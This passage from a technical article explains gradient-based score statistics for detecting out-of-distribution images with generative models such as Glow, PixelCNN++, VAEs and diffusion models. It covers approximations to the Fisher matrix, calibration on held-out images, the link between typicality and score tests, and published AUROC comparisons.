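Several other methods handle these layers too. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) extends the backpropagation formula to convolutions and also describes running a copy of the model for each image in parallel. *Auto-Vectorizing TensorFlow Graphs* (2019) presents a tool that automatically turns a loop over images into batched operations. JAX, another machine learning framework, offers a similar transformation. The programmer writes the gradient for one image, and JAX turns it into a function that returns a separate gradient for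 each image in a batch, as *Adaptive Optimization with Examplewise Gradients* (2021) shows.

For PyTorch, Bergamin and colleagues recommend the BackPACK library. Opacus, a PyTorch library for training with differential privacy, also needs a separate gradient for each example. According to *Inverse-Free Fast Natural Gradient Descent Method for Deep Learning* (2024), it gets these gradients by attaching extra code to each layer, but the software also computes the average gradient unnecessarily.

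Memory then becomes the bottleneck. The gradient of a model with 44 million weights takes up 176 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, so storing a separate gradient for each of 64 images takes about 11 gigabytes. *Adaptive Optimization with Examplewise Gradients* avoids most of this by keeping per-example gradients in memory for only one layer at a time. A score detector can do the same if its Fisher matrix has no terms linking different layers. It reduces each layer's gradient to one number per image and frees the memory before moving to the next layer.

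### Why the exact matrix is out of reach

The Glow model that Dauncey and colleagues trained has about 44 million weights. Its Fisher information matrix would take about 7,700 terabytes to store. Inverting the matrix would take something like $10^{23}$ operations, because the work grows with the cube of the matrix's size.

The Fisher information matrix generally has no inverse, even with unlimited hardware, because some changes to the weights leave the model's distribution unchanged. Many networks, for example, contain units that replace negative values with zero and leave positive values alone. Doubling every weight leading into such a unit and halving every weight leading out of it leaves the network's output the same for all images. This case is fairly harmless, since the statistic can leave out directions in which the gradient is zero for every image.

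Estimating the matrix from a limited number of images causes a worse problem. An average of $gg^\top$ over $T$ images has rank at most $T$, so 50,000 images can cover at most 50,000 directions, about 0.1% of the 44 million. The estimate is zero in the remaining directions, but a new image's gradient will usually have some component in them. Keeping that component means dividing by zero, while dropping it discards the part of the gradient that no training image shares, which could be the best evidence that the image is unfamiliar. A practical substitute has to make an assumption about these directions.

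### Substitutes for the matrix

A model with two weights shows what is lost by using a substitute for the exact matrix. Suppose the gradients of ordinary images average zero, with standard deviations of 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second, and a correlation of 0.9 between the two. The table gives the statistic for three possible gradients, computed with the exact matrix and with each of three substitutes.

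| Gradient | Exact matrix | Diagonal | Identity | Largest direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(10, 1)$ | 1.05 | 2 | 101 | 1.00 |
| $(10, -1)$ | 20 | 2 | 101 | 0.97 |
| $(0, 5)$ | 132 | 25 | 25 | 0.002 |
| Average for ordinary images | 2 | 2 | 101 | 1 |

The first gradient is ordinary. The second has entries of ordinary size but opposite signs, which is rare when the correlation is 0.9, and only the exact matrix gives it an unusual score. The third is five standard deviations from the mean on the second weight. The diagonal detects this, but the other two substitutes rank the third gradient as the least unusual of the three.

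Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, list the identity, the diagonal and a Kronecker-factored matrix as common choices. The identity is the simplest. It turns the statistic into the squared length of the gradient,

$$S = \lVert g\rVert^2,$$

and discards all information about how much each entry normally varies. Dauncey and colleagues found that gradient sizes in Glow and diffusion models differ by orders of magnitude from layer to layer, so the layers with the largest gradients can drown out the rest.

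The diagonal keeps the typical size of each entry and discards every correlation. With the adjustments that Bergamin and colleagues considered, the statistic is

$$S = \sum_i \frac{g_i^2}{(D_i + \varepsilon)^{\xi}}.$$

The paper sets $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ and the exponent $\xi = 1$. Lowering $\xi$ below 1 makes extreme values of $D_i$ matter less, and as $\xi$ approaches 0 the formula becomes the squared gradient length. For the Glow model with 44 million weights, the diagonal takes up only 176 megabytes. Yann LeCun used a similar approximation for second derivatives in 1987 and called it "outrageously simplifying".

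The damping term $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when a weight's gradient is nearly always zero. It can also silence weights that carry information. Because $D_i$ is an average of squares, a weight whose gradient is typically around $10^{-4}$ has $D_i \approx 10^{-8}$, and damping halves its contribution. At $10^{-6}$, the weight contributes about one ten-thousandth of what it should. Dauncey and colleagues raise this objection, since whole layers of their models have very small gradients. (They also describe Bergamin and colleagues' $D_i$ as the squared gradient of a single input. It is an average over training images. With a single input's own square in the denominator, nearly every term would equal 1.)

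Dauncey and colleagues' own method treats the Fisher matrix of each layer as an unknown multiple of the identity. For layer $j$, with weights $\theta_j$, they compute

$$f_j = \lVert\nabla_{\theta_j}\ell\rVert^2.$$

They then fit a normal distribution to $\log f_j$ on held-out images, with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. Apart from a constant, the OOD score is

$$\sum_j \frac{(\log f_j - \mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}.$$

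The detector doesn't need to estimate the unknown multiples, because the logarithm turns each one into an added constant, which $\mu_j$ absorbs. The paper's Glow model has 1,353 layers, so the detector stores 2,706 numbers, two per layer. It discards differences between weights in the same layer, along with all correlations. Adding up the layers also treats them as independent, although the gradient lengths of neighbouring layers are strongly correlated. This correlation fades quickly as the distance between layers grows.

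This OOD score squares the deviation, so unlike the score statistic, it is high for unusually small gradients as well as unusually large ones. The layer-wise detector would flag the zero vector that the score test misses in Bergamin and colleagues' example, because the logarithm of a zero gradient length is minus infinity.

To support the approximation, Dauncey and colleagues estimated small pieces of the Fisher matrix from 1,024 images drawn from Glow. Each piece covered up to 50 weights from randomly chosen layers. The diagonal entries were on average about five times as large as the off-diagonal ones, but there are far more off-diagonal entries, so their combined effect can be large. Suppose a layer has 1,000 weights whose gradients all have the same variance and a correlation of 0.2 with one another. The gradient's variance is then 251 times as large along the direction in which all the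 weights change equally as along any perpendicular direction, and a diagonal matrix misses this difference entirely. Correlations of mixed sign would make the error smaller. The finding also supports only dropping the off-diagonal entries, whereas using a multiple of the identity requires the diagonal entries within a layer to be similar too.

Kronecker-factored approximations keep some of the correlations within a layer. In a fully connected layer, the exact Fisher block is the average of $(hh^\top)\otimes(\delta\delta^\top)$, where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. The approximation averages the two factors separately:

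$$F_{\text{layer}} \approx A\otimes B, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top], \qquad B = \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top].$$

For a layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs, the exact block has 25.6 billion entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 320,000. The layer's share of the score statistic becomes $(h^\top A^{-1}h)(\delta^\top B^{-1}\delta)$. The first factor measures how unusual the layer's input $h$ is, and the second measures how unusual its backpropagated gradient $\delta$ is. The approximation ignores any dependence between $h$ and $\delta$, as well as correlations between layers.

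Choi and colleagues used a refined version called EKFAC for their VAEs. It takes the eigenvectors of $A$ and $B$ as new axes and measures the average squared gradient along each, so it is a diagonal approximation after a rotation. Within a layer, it loses only the correlation that remains after rotating. For Glow, they used the plain diagonal instead to save time. Bergamin and colleagues avoided Kronecker factors because they are not defined for every type of layer in current models.

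A low-rank approximation keeps the $k$ directions $v_i$ in which the gradient varies most, with variances $\lambda_i$:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{(v_i^\top g)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

It can represent correlations between any weights, even in different layers. Like Kim and colleagues' test, it discards the directions that count most in the exact formula, which here are the ones in which ordinary gradients vary little. That is why it misses the gradient $(0, 5)$ in the last column of the table. One remedy is to assign all the remaining directions a single small variance $\lambda$ and add to the statistic the squared length of the gradient's component in those directions, divided by $\lambda$. Storing 20 directions for the 44-million-weight Glow takes 3.5 gigabytes, and finding them adds to the one-off work.

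### A case for the unweighted gradient

There is a statistical argument for using the identity matrix, though it seems the crudest substitute. Goeman (2006), in *Statistical methods for microarray data*, worked with van de Geer and van Houwelingen on testing a null hypothesis when there are more parameters than observations. No test can detect every departure from the null in this situation, because some departures change nothing observable, so the three researchers looked for the test with the best average power. An OOD detector is an extreme case, with one image and millions of weights.

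They treat the departure from the null parameters as random, with mean zero and covariance $\tau^2\Sigma$. Averaging the likelihood over these departures leaves one unknown, $\tau^2$, and the null hypothesis becomes $\tau^2 = 0$. The score test for $\tau^2$ uses

$$\tfrac12\, g^\top\Sigma\, g - \tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma J),$$

where $J$ is the curvature of the log-likelihood for the observed data and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries. If $\Sigma$ is the identity, the first term is half the squared length of the gradient. Goeman and his co-authors proved that, of all tests with the same false alarm rate, this one gains power fastest as the parameters move away from the null, on average over random directions. It needs no refit. The documentation of the accompanying software on R-universe notes that the test still works when the alternative model cannot be fitted to the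 data.

Setting $\Sigma$ to the inverse Fisher information makes the first term half the score statistic. Choosing $\Sigma$ therefore means choosing which departures to look for. The identity matrix makes weight changes of equal size equally likely, however much they affect the distribution. The inverse Fisher information makes large changes more likely in the directions that affect the distribution least.

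Goeman and his co-authors compared weighted and unweighted tests by simulating outcomes from the activity of 52 genes in 294 patients. The weighted test was the F-test, the standard test for a regression, which weights directions as the score statistic does. In one set of simulations, the genes explained 5% of the variation in the outcome. The unweighted test detected the signal 92% of the time when it lay mainly in the directions where gene activity varied most, but 7% of the time when it lay mainly in the directions where activity varied least. The F-test detected it 35% of the time in both cases. By analogy, the plain gradient length, which is also unweighted, should work well if unfamiliar images stand out in directions where gradients already vary a lot, and badly if they stand out in directions where gradients vary little.

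This only loosely supports using the gradient length with a neural network. The proof concerns small departures from the null, and OOD images may be far from it. The gradient length also leaves out the curvature term, which is constant in a linear regression with known error variance but differs between images in a network. That term matters even in example B, where only the variance is free. The squared gradients at $x = 0.1$ and $x = 1.41$ are almost equal, at 0.245 and 0.25, but subtracting the curvature gives 0.735 and about −1.25.

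The argument also assumes that the weights are on similar scales. This is more plausible within a layer than across a whole network, which favours Dauncey and colleagues' use of a separate gradient length for each layer over a single length for the full gradient.

### Model samples or training images

Bergamin and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix from training images rather than images drawn from the model, as Choi and colleagues did for ROSE. One reason was speed, since a good estimate needs many images and PixelCNN generates them one pixel at a time.

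The two estimates can differ when the model does not match the training distribution. Suppose the data come from a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. A developer fits a normal distribution with a free variance, and training correctly gives a variance of 1. The Fisher information under the model is 0.5, but the average squared score over the training data is 1.25. The score statistic averages 2.5 over the training data with the first estimate and 1 with the second.

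Calibration removes this difference when the model has one parameter, but with many weights the difference can vary by direction, so the choice of matrix can change which images rank as most unusual.

Using training images also gives the statistic a meaning that does not depend on the model being right. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a group, relative to how widely the group spreads in each direction. If training reached a maximum of the likelihood, the training gradients average zero, and the matrix

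$$C = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t g_t^\top$$

is their covariance. Then $g^\top C^{-1}g$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the new image's gradient and the average training gradient. However badly the model fits, a large value still means that the gradient is unlike those of the training images.

Training often stops before it reaches a maximum, which leaves the average gradient not quite zero. One could subtract this average before computing the statistic. Bergamin and colleagues tested a closely related statistic that does this, but it detected OOD images about as well as the score statistic, so they kept the simpler formula.

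### Calibration on held-out images

The diagonal version without damping has an average over the training images equal to the number of parameters, because each $g_i^2/D_i$ averages 1. The exact score statistic has the same average under the null hypothesis. Setting a threshold also requires knowing how the values spread around that average.

For a single image, the score statistic follows the chi-squared distribution from large-sample theory if the gradient is normally distributed, but the gradient may not be. In example B, the statistic has a variance of 14, compared with 2 for the chi-squared distribution.

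Ignoring correlations can distort the spread much more. For 44 million weights, the chi-squared distribution has a mean of 44 million and a standard deviation of about 9,400. If the gradient entries were normal but perfectly correlated, the diagonal statistic would have the same mean but a standard deviation of about 62 million. The standard deviation for real networks presumably lies between these extremes.

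The chi-squared threshold would also be very sensitive to small errors. A model may fit its training images slightly better than new ones, which makes the gradients smaller on the training images. If the statistic averaged 1% higher on held-out photographs than on training photographs, the excess would be 440,000, or 47 standard deviations, and the detector would flag almost every ordinary photograph.

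Goeman and his co-authors also found no general formula for the null distribution of their test. Computing the statistic on held-out images solves this problem, because it shows what values ordinary inputs produce.

The number of held-out images limits how precise the p-values can be. Bergamin and colleagues set aside 3,000 for CIFAR-10. A threshold with a 1% false alarm rate then depends on the 30 highest values, and chance typically moves the true rate by about 0.2 percentage points. If a new image's value exceeds all 3,000, the fraction of held-out values at least as high gives a p-value of zero. Counting the new image in the group gives a safer figure of 1/3,001.

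Most images with small p-values can still be ordinary when OOD images are rare. If one scan in a thousand is OOD, a detector that catches every OOD scan and has a 1% false alarm rate would flag about ten ordinary scans for each OOD one. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged inputs by adjusting the threshold to the whole set of p-values. Bergamin and colleagues applied it to a detector that combined the score and typicality tests. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, settings meant to keep this share below 20% flagged only five images, all of them ordinary. Although the procedure can make a detector flag fewer images, it doesn't make up for a statistic that separates OOD images from ordinary ones poorly.

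### Changing how the images are represented

The density of an image depends on the units used to describe it. Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 photographs from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness. The conversion preserves the pictures, but it changed their log-densities by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the photograph. The gap that Nalisnick and colleagues found with Glow between photographs and house numbers was only about 1.08 bits per dimension. Changing the colour system could therefore change whether the same picture passes a likelihood threshold.

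Dauncey and colleagues proved that the score does not have this problem. Let $t = T(x)$ be a smooth, invertible change of representation. The density of the same image in the new representation is

$$p^{\text{new}}_\theta(t) = p_\theta(x)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the last factor into an added term,

$$\log p^{\text{new}}_\theta(t) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log\left|\det\frac{\partial T}{\partial x}\right|.$$

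The added term depends on the image but not on the weights, so its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is zero. The log-likelihood therefore has the same gradient in both representations. The Fisher matrix, which is an average of products of gradients, is also the same, and so are all the substitutes. The proof also holds for VAEs, because their lower bound on the log-likelihood shifts by the same term, which leaves its gradient unchanged.

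The result applies to a single trained model expressed in two representations. A network trained from scratch on hue, saturation and brightness would learn different weights and might flag different images. The change of representation must also be reversible, and shrinking an image is not. When Bergamin and colleagues resized the CelebA faces with a different interpolation method, the AUROC of the score statistic for one Glow model went from 0.66 to 0.93.

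The exact score statistic stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of parameters, but its substitutes don't all share this property. The diagonal version without damping stays the same if one rescales individual weights, and Dauncey and colleagues' version does if one rescales whole layers. The plain gradient length can change in either case. If a developer stored one layer's weights in units ten times as large and adjusted the network to compensate, that layer's contribution to the squared length would grow a hundredfold, although the model would still define the same distribution.

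## How well the score statistic detects unfamiliar inputs

For each training collection, Bergamin and colleagues tested the diagonal score statistic on two PixelCNN++ models (a refined PixelCNN), two Glow models that differ only in their optimiser, and one hierarchical VAE with three layers of codes. Every detector scored one image at a time.

The table gives their AUROCs. "Gradient length" is the score statistic with the identity matrix in place of the Fisher matrix. "Typicality" is the distance between an image's log-likelihood and the average log-likelihood of the training images. The last column combines typicality and the score statistic into one OOD score, using a method explained below.

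| Trained on, OOD data | Model | Likelihood | Gradient length | Typicality | Score statistic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | PixelCNN++ (dropout) | 0.076 | 0.871 | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 |
| | PixelCNN++ (no dropout) | 0.105 | 0.953 | 0.758 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| | Glow (RMSProp) | 0.197 | 0.890 | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 |
| | Glow (Adam) | 0.122 | 0.771 | 0.699 | 0.875 | 0.884 |
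| | Hierarchical VAE | 0.262 | 0.871 | 0.488 | 0.958 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | PixelCNN++ (own training) | 0.155 | 0.801 | 0.646 | 0.641 | 0.683 |
| | PixelCNN++ (downloaded) | 0.157 | 0.792 | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.730 |
| | Glow (RMSProp) | 0.063 | 0.859 | 0.865 | 0.794 | 0.868 |
| | Glow (Adam) | 0.063 | 0.784 | 0.862 | 0.766 | 0.861 |
| | Hierarchical VAE | 0.064 | 0.807 | 0.868 | 0.734 | 0.860 |

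The score statistic works well when the training data are pictures of clothing and the OOD inputs are handwritten digits. It beats typicality with all five models, and it ranks the images correctly where plain likelihood ranks them backwards.

The score statistic does much worse at telling photographs from house numbers. Typicality does better than it with four of the five models, and gradient length does better with all five, so dividing by the diagonal Fisher entries made detection worse on this pair. Bergamin and colleagues suspect that the diagonal is a poor approximation for the larger networks they used on photographs. ROSE, which selects layers, reached 0.940 on the same pair with a different Glow model.

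No detector in the comparison could reliably tell CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The score statistic achieved between 0.53 and 0.58, and no other detector exceeded 0.60. Both datasets contain small photographs of everyday things and differ only in their categories, which barely affect how well a generative model fits the pixels.

### The same pairs in reverse

Gradient length no longer looks like the better choice for photographs when one swaps the training and OOD data. The next table shows the models that Bergamin and colleagues trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs.

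| Model trained on SVHN | Likelihood | Gradient length | Score statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.982 | 0.267 | 0.954 |
| Glow (RMSProp) | 0.992 | 0.918 | 0.982 |
| Glow (Adam) | 0.991 | 0.566 | 0.964 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.994 | 0.101 | 0.986 |

An AUROC of 0.101 means that a photograph has a shorter gradient than an ordinary house number about 90% of the time. House numbers also had longer gradients under the hierarchical VAE trained on photographs, which is why gradient length scored 0.807 in that case. With this architecture, then, house numbers have longer gradients whichever collection the model was trained on, and the same is true of PixelCNN++. As with likelihood, the ranking reflects the images more than the training data.

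The Fisher weighting removes most of that bias. Across these two pairs and the corresponding pairs of clothing and digits, the score statistic's lowest result is 0.641, compared with 0.101 for gradient length. The score statistic is the better choice for a developer who doesn't know what the OOD inputs will look like, even though it does worse on the best-known benchmark.

Differences of a few hundredths in AUROC between detectors mean little, because the score statistic's performance varies a lot between models that fit equally well. Bergamin and colleagues compared two checkpoints of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 with RMSProp, both at 3.62 bits per dimension. Against SVHN, the score statistic's AUROC was 0.794 at one checkpoint and 0.689 at the other, while typicality's was 0.865 and 0.853. Over five training runs of the hierarchical VAE, the standard deviation of the AUROC was 0.026 for the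 score statistic and 0.003 for typicality.

### Typicality as a score test

The zero vector in the earlier Gaussian example has the highest density of any input, yet the model almost never produces anything close to it, because there is far more space away from the peak. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposed to flag inputs whose log-likelihood is far from average in either direction:

$$T(x) = \big|\log p_{\theta_0}(x) - \mathbb{E}[\log p_{\theta_0}]\big|.$$

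Estimating the average log-likelihood from training images gave markedly better detection than estimating it from the model's samples. The test compares a batch's average log-likelihood with this estimate. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and a false alarm rate of about 1%, it flagged 42% of two-image batches of house-number images and every batch of ten.

Bergamin and colleagues present typicality as a measure of distance between two samples, a different kind of test from the parametric ones. But it is also a score test, for a family with a single parameter. Write $p$ for the trained model's distribution and define

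$$p_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)^\beta}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \int p(x)^\beta\,dx.$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is the trained model. Larger values concentrate the distribution on its high-density regions, and smaller values spread it out. The null hypothesis is $\beta = 1$. The log-likelihood is $\beta\log p(x) - \log Z(\beta)$, and the derivative of $\log Z$ at $\beta = 1$ is $\int p\log p\,dx$, the model's average log-likelihood. The score is therefore

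$$\left.\frac{\partial}{\partial\beta}\log p_\beta(x)\right|_{\beta=1} = \log p(x) - \mathbb{E}_p[\log p].$$

The Fisher information is the variance of $\log p$ over the model's own samples, so the score statistic is

$$S_\beta = \frac{\big(\log p(x) - \mathbb{E}_p[\log p]\big)^2}{\operatorname{Var}_p(\log p)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every input, so $S_\beta$ ranks inputs as $T$ does if both use the same average. The derivation requires $Z(\beta)$ to be finite near $\beta = 1$, which is always true for pixels with 256 possible values.

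Avoiding refitting helps especially with this family, because a likelihood ratio test would need $Z(\hat\beta)$, an integral over all possible images that nobody can compute for a deep model. The score test needs only the average log-likelihood, which we get by running the training images through the model once.

A test with one parameter can detect only one kind of change. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CelebA, the average log-likelihood of CIFAR-10 photographs was closer to the training average than that of held-out faces, so no batch size would let the test reliably separate the two collections. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about a fifth of CIFAR-100 batches, even at 150 images per batch.

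### Combining the two by Fisher's method

Because typicality and the score statistic test different parameters, an input that one misses may still stand out on the other. They have very different scales, so Bergamin and colleagues first turn each into a p-value on held-out images. They then combine the two p-values with a method that Ronald Fisher published in 1925:

$$X^2 = -2\big(\ln p_S + \ln p_T\big).$$

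If the null hypothesis is true and the two statistics are independent, $X^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. The combined p-value is then $P(1-\ln P)$, where $P = p_S\,p_T$. Two borderline p-values of 0.05 give 0.017, which is stronger evidence than either alone. A p-value of 0.01 and one of 0.9 give 0.051, so an uninformative statistic can weaken strong evidence from the other.

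Combining the score statistic with typicality gave a higher AUROC than either alone for three of the five models on clothing against digits, and for three of the five on photographs against house numbers. But for the Glow trained on clothing using RMSProp, typicality was at chance, and combining it with the score statistic lowered the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.860. The combination also did worse than the score statistic alone for all five models trained on CIFAR-10 when the OOD data were CelebA faces that Bergamin and colleagues had shrunk with PyTorch's default method.

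*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) describes an alternative called the density of states estimator, or DoSE. It fits a smooth curve to the values that each statistic takes on ordinary inputs, then flags inputs whose values are rare, so it also flags unusually low values of the score statistic. When Bergamin and colleagues gave DoSE the same two statistics, Fisher's method did better on all five models for house numbers and on three of five for digits. The original DoSE uses statistics designed for each type of model, such as the separate terms of Glow's log-likelihood. Fisher's method did better than that version in four of eight comparisons and worse in the other four.

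One could also put $\beta$ and the network's weights into a single score test. If their scores were uncorrelated on ordinary inputs, the joint statistic would be the sum of the two separate statistics. However, $\beta$ would contribute 1 on average and a network with a million weights would contribute a million, so typicality would hardly affect the result. Fisher's method instead weights the two statistics equally.

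### Blind spots in a Gaussian model

Bergamin and colleagues justify the combination with two examples in which nothing is wrong with the model. Both use the Gaussian model described earlier, with $D$ free means, all correctly learned as 0, and variances fixed at 1. For $n$ inputs, the statistics are

$$S = \|x_1 + \dots + x_n\|^2, \qquad T = \left|\frac{\|x_1\|^2 + \dots + \|x_n\|^2}{2n} - \frac D2\right|.$$

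(The full score statistic also divides by $n$, which does not affect the ranking of batches of the same size.)

The score statistic does not detect the first example, the zero vector. Typicality does, because with $D = 3{,}072$ the vector's log-likelihood is 39 standard deviations above the average. Raising a standard normal density to the power $\beta$ changes its variance to $1/\beta$, so $\beta$ supplies the adjustable variance that the model lacks.

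In the second example, the OOD inputs come from the same normal distribution restricted to positive values. A draw from the model would have all positive entries by chance only once in $2^{3072}$ times. Typicality cannot detect this because changing signs doesn't change $\|x\|^2$. Bergamin and colleagues show that the score statistic can detect it when given two inputs. Ordinary pairs have $S$ close to 6,144, with a standard deviation of 157. Two all-positive inputs point in similar directions, which adds about $2D\mu^2$ to $S$, where $\mu \approx 0.80$ is the average of a positive entry. This brings $S$ to about 10,055, which is 25 standard deviations above the value for ordinary pairs.

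With a single input, the score statistic is $\|x\|^2$, which has the same distribution for all-positive inputs as for ordinary ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Typicality reduces to $|S - D|/2$, so in this model it is the score statistic with a two-sided threshold, and combining the two adds no information. The example therefore supports combining them for pairs of inputs, but not for single inputs, the setting in which Bergamin and colleagues ran most of their experiments.

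A low correlation is also weak evidence that the score and typicality statistics are independent. In the Gaussian model with one input, their correlation would be only about 0.02, even though the score statistic completely determines typicality. Fisher's method with a nominal false alarm rate of 1% would then flag about 2.6% of ordinary inputs if it treated the two as independent. Bergamin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.014 for one PixelCNN++ model on held-out clothing images. Their better evidence for independence is that $X^2$ closely followed its expected chi-squared distribution for that model. A developer can avoid assuming independence by calibrating $X^2$ itself on held-out images.

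The score statistic would detect a single all-positive input if the model had one mean $m$ shared by all $D$ dimensions. The score would then be the sum of the entries, and the statistic would be that sum squared and divided by $D$. It averages 1 for ordinary inputs and about 1,956 for all-positive ones. With $D$ separate means, each mean gets only one observation, so a consistent shift is indistinguishable from chance once the statistic squares and sums the entries. The score statistic can only detect departures that the model's parameters can express, and with one input it detects them best when many parts of the image provide evidence about the same parameter.

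Neural networks share weights heavily, so they have less of a blind spot than the model with separate means. But the score statistic does fail in practice with simpler models. When Bergamin and colleagues fitted mixtures of 50 and 100 Gaussians to CIFAR-10, it had AUROCs of 0.351 and 0.329 against SVHN, well below chance. They attribute this to the models' poor fit. The blind spot at the origin may also contribute. Inputs near the centre of a mixture component have small gradients with respect to the means, and smooth, low-contrast house numbers may lie closer to these centres than photographs do.

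### Two inputs at a time

Testing two images together helped the score statistic greatly on one pair of datasets and very little on another. With clothing as the training data and digits as the OOD data, its AUROC rose from 0.875–0.958 to 0.959–0.988. With photographs and house numbers, it rose only from 0.641 to 0.656 for one PixelCNN++ and from 0.707 to 0.724 for the other, while the typicality test improved from about 0.65 to 0.77 for both models. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, no method's AUROC exceeded 0.63, even with two images.

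The reason probably lies in how the score statistic treats a batch. It adds the gradients before squaring them, so gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. Suppose the gradients of OOD inputs have mean $m$ and covariance $C$. With the exact Fisher information matrix $I$ for one input, the statistic for $n$ inputs averages

$$\mathbb{E}[S_n] = \operatorname{tr}(I^{-1}C) + n\, m^\top I^{-1} m.$$

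Only the second term grows with batch size. It is zero if the average OOD gradient is zero, which happens when the trained parameters already fit the OOD data as well as the model can. In the earlier Laplace example, the statistic averages 2.5 instead of 1 whatever the batch size.

The small gains with PixelCNN++ suggest that the gradients for house-number images are larger than normal but point in largely different directions, at least after the diagonal weighting. If so, averaging the images' separate score statistics would probably work better than squaring their summed gradient.

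### Layer-wise gradients on twenty pairs

Dauncey and colleagues ran a broader test with their own OOD score, which compares each layer's gradient length with its usual value. They used SVHN, CelebA, CIFAR-10, GTSRB (photographs of German traffic signs) and ImageNet32 (varied photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels). They trained a model on each collection and tested it against the other four, which gives 20 pairs. The table shows the average AUROC over these pairs.

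| Model | Images per test | Typicality | Layer-wise gradients | Pairs on which gradients did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 1 | 0.726 | 0.852 | 17 of 20 |
| Glow | 5 | 0.845 | 0.969 | 15 of 20 |
| Diffusion | 1 | 0.704 | 0.726 | 10 of 20 |
| Diffusion | 5 | 0.813 | 0.879 | 11 of 20 |
| VAE | 1 | 0.500 | 0.542 | 15 of 20 |

The averages conceal large differences between pairs. The next table shows some of the best and worst results for single images.

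| Trained on | OOD data | Glow, typicality | Glow, gradients | Diffusion, typicality | Diffusion, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | SVHN | 0.347 | 0.986 | 0.466 | 0.853 |
| CelebA | GTSRB | 0.820 | 1.000 | 0.820 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.901 | 0.557 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.368 | 0.516 | 0.341 | 0.566 |
| ImageNet32 | SVHN | 0.892 | 0.801 | 0.878 | 0.621 |
| ImageNet32 | CelebA | 0.286 | 0.300 | 0.284 | 0.357 |

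Gradients work best when the training collection is narrow, such as faces or traffic signs. With the models trained on ImageNet32, both methods rank celebrity faces as more ordinary than held-out ImageNet32 images. Dauncey and colleagues question whether a detector trained on such varied photographs should reject other photographs at all, and point out that no meaningful boundary separates CIFAR-10 from ImageNet32. Their point is fair for those two collections, which both include animals and vehicles, but less convincing for a collection of only celebrity portraits.

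Testing five images at once improves detection with Glow in these hard cases. The AUROC for faces rises from 0.300 to 0.851 with the model trained on ImageNet32, and from 0.516 to 0.953 with the one trained on CIFAR-10. The formula for $n$ inputs would predict this improvement if the faces' gradients share a direction. But a hospital would rarely receive five unfamiliar scans in a row and know to test them together.

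The diffusion model's score of 0.557 on photographs against house numbers is a serious weakness, because it is close to chance on the pair that prompted this line of research. Using a single denoising step may be part of the problem. With five images per test, the gradient method scored 0.846 on this pair at the least noisy step, 0.935 at step 64 and 0.809 at step 512. The least noisy step was still the best on average over all 20 pairs.

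One of the Glow results also looks doubtful. The layer-wise OOD score has an AUROC of 0.997 on single traffic-sign images under the model trained on ImageNet32. When Dauncey and colleagues combined the same layer-wise lengths with Fisher's method, the AUROC for this pair of datasets fell to 0.448, while no other pair changed by more than about 0.12. The gap is hard to explain because the two formulas treat very large deviations almost identically. Without this pair, the average AUROC for gradients is 0.844, so their overall advantage over typicality does not depend on it.

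The 0.875 for layer-wise gradients on CIFAR-10 against SVHN can't reliably be compared with the 0.766 and 0.794 that Bergamin and colleagues got from the diagonal score statistic, because the two papers' Glow models may behave differently. Typicality scored about 0.86 in both papers, but the two Glow checkpoints described earlier also had similar typicality results, and their score statistics differed by 0.105. Dauncey and colleagues did not run the other gradient methods and do not claim that theirs is better.

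### Partly trained models

The VAE, which detected OOD inputs at a near-chance rate, also generated poor samples that captured the colours of the training images but not recognisable objects. Dauncey and colleagues concluded that detection depends mainly on the quality of the generative model. Montazeran and Köthe's results seem to contradict this. They trained Glow models for up to 250 epochs (passes through the training data) and computed the same layer-wise OOD score at several earlier points. The unfinished models often detected OOD images as well as the finished ones or better.

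Longer training weakened detection most clearly for a Glow trained on house numbers. Its AUROCs for single images ranged from 0.956 to 0.985 across the four OOD collections after 10 epochs, but from 0.909 to 0.938 after full training. Montazeran and Köthe suggest that the method mainly responds to simple features such as colours and textures, which a model learns early.

A partly trained model's parameters don't maximise the likelihood, so its average training gradient is not zero and the usual derivation of the score test doesn't apply. The layer-wise OOD score can still work, because it compares each gradient length with the lengths for held-out images from the same collection rather than assuming that ordinary gradients are small.

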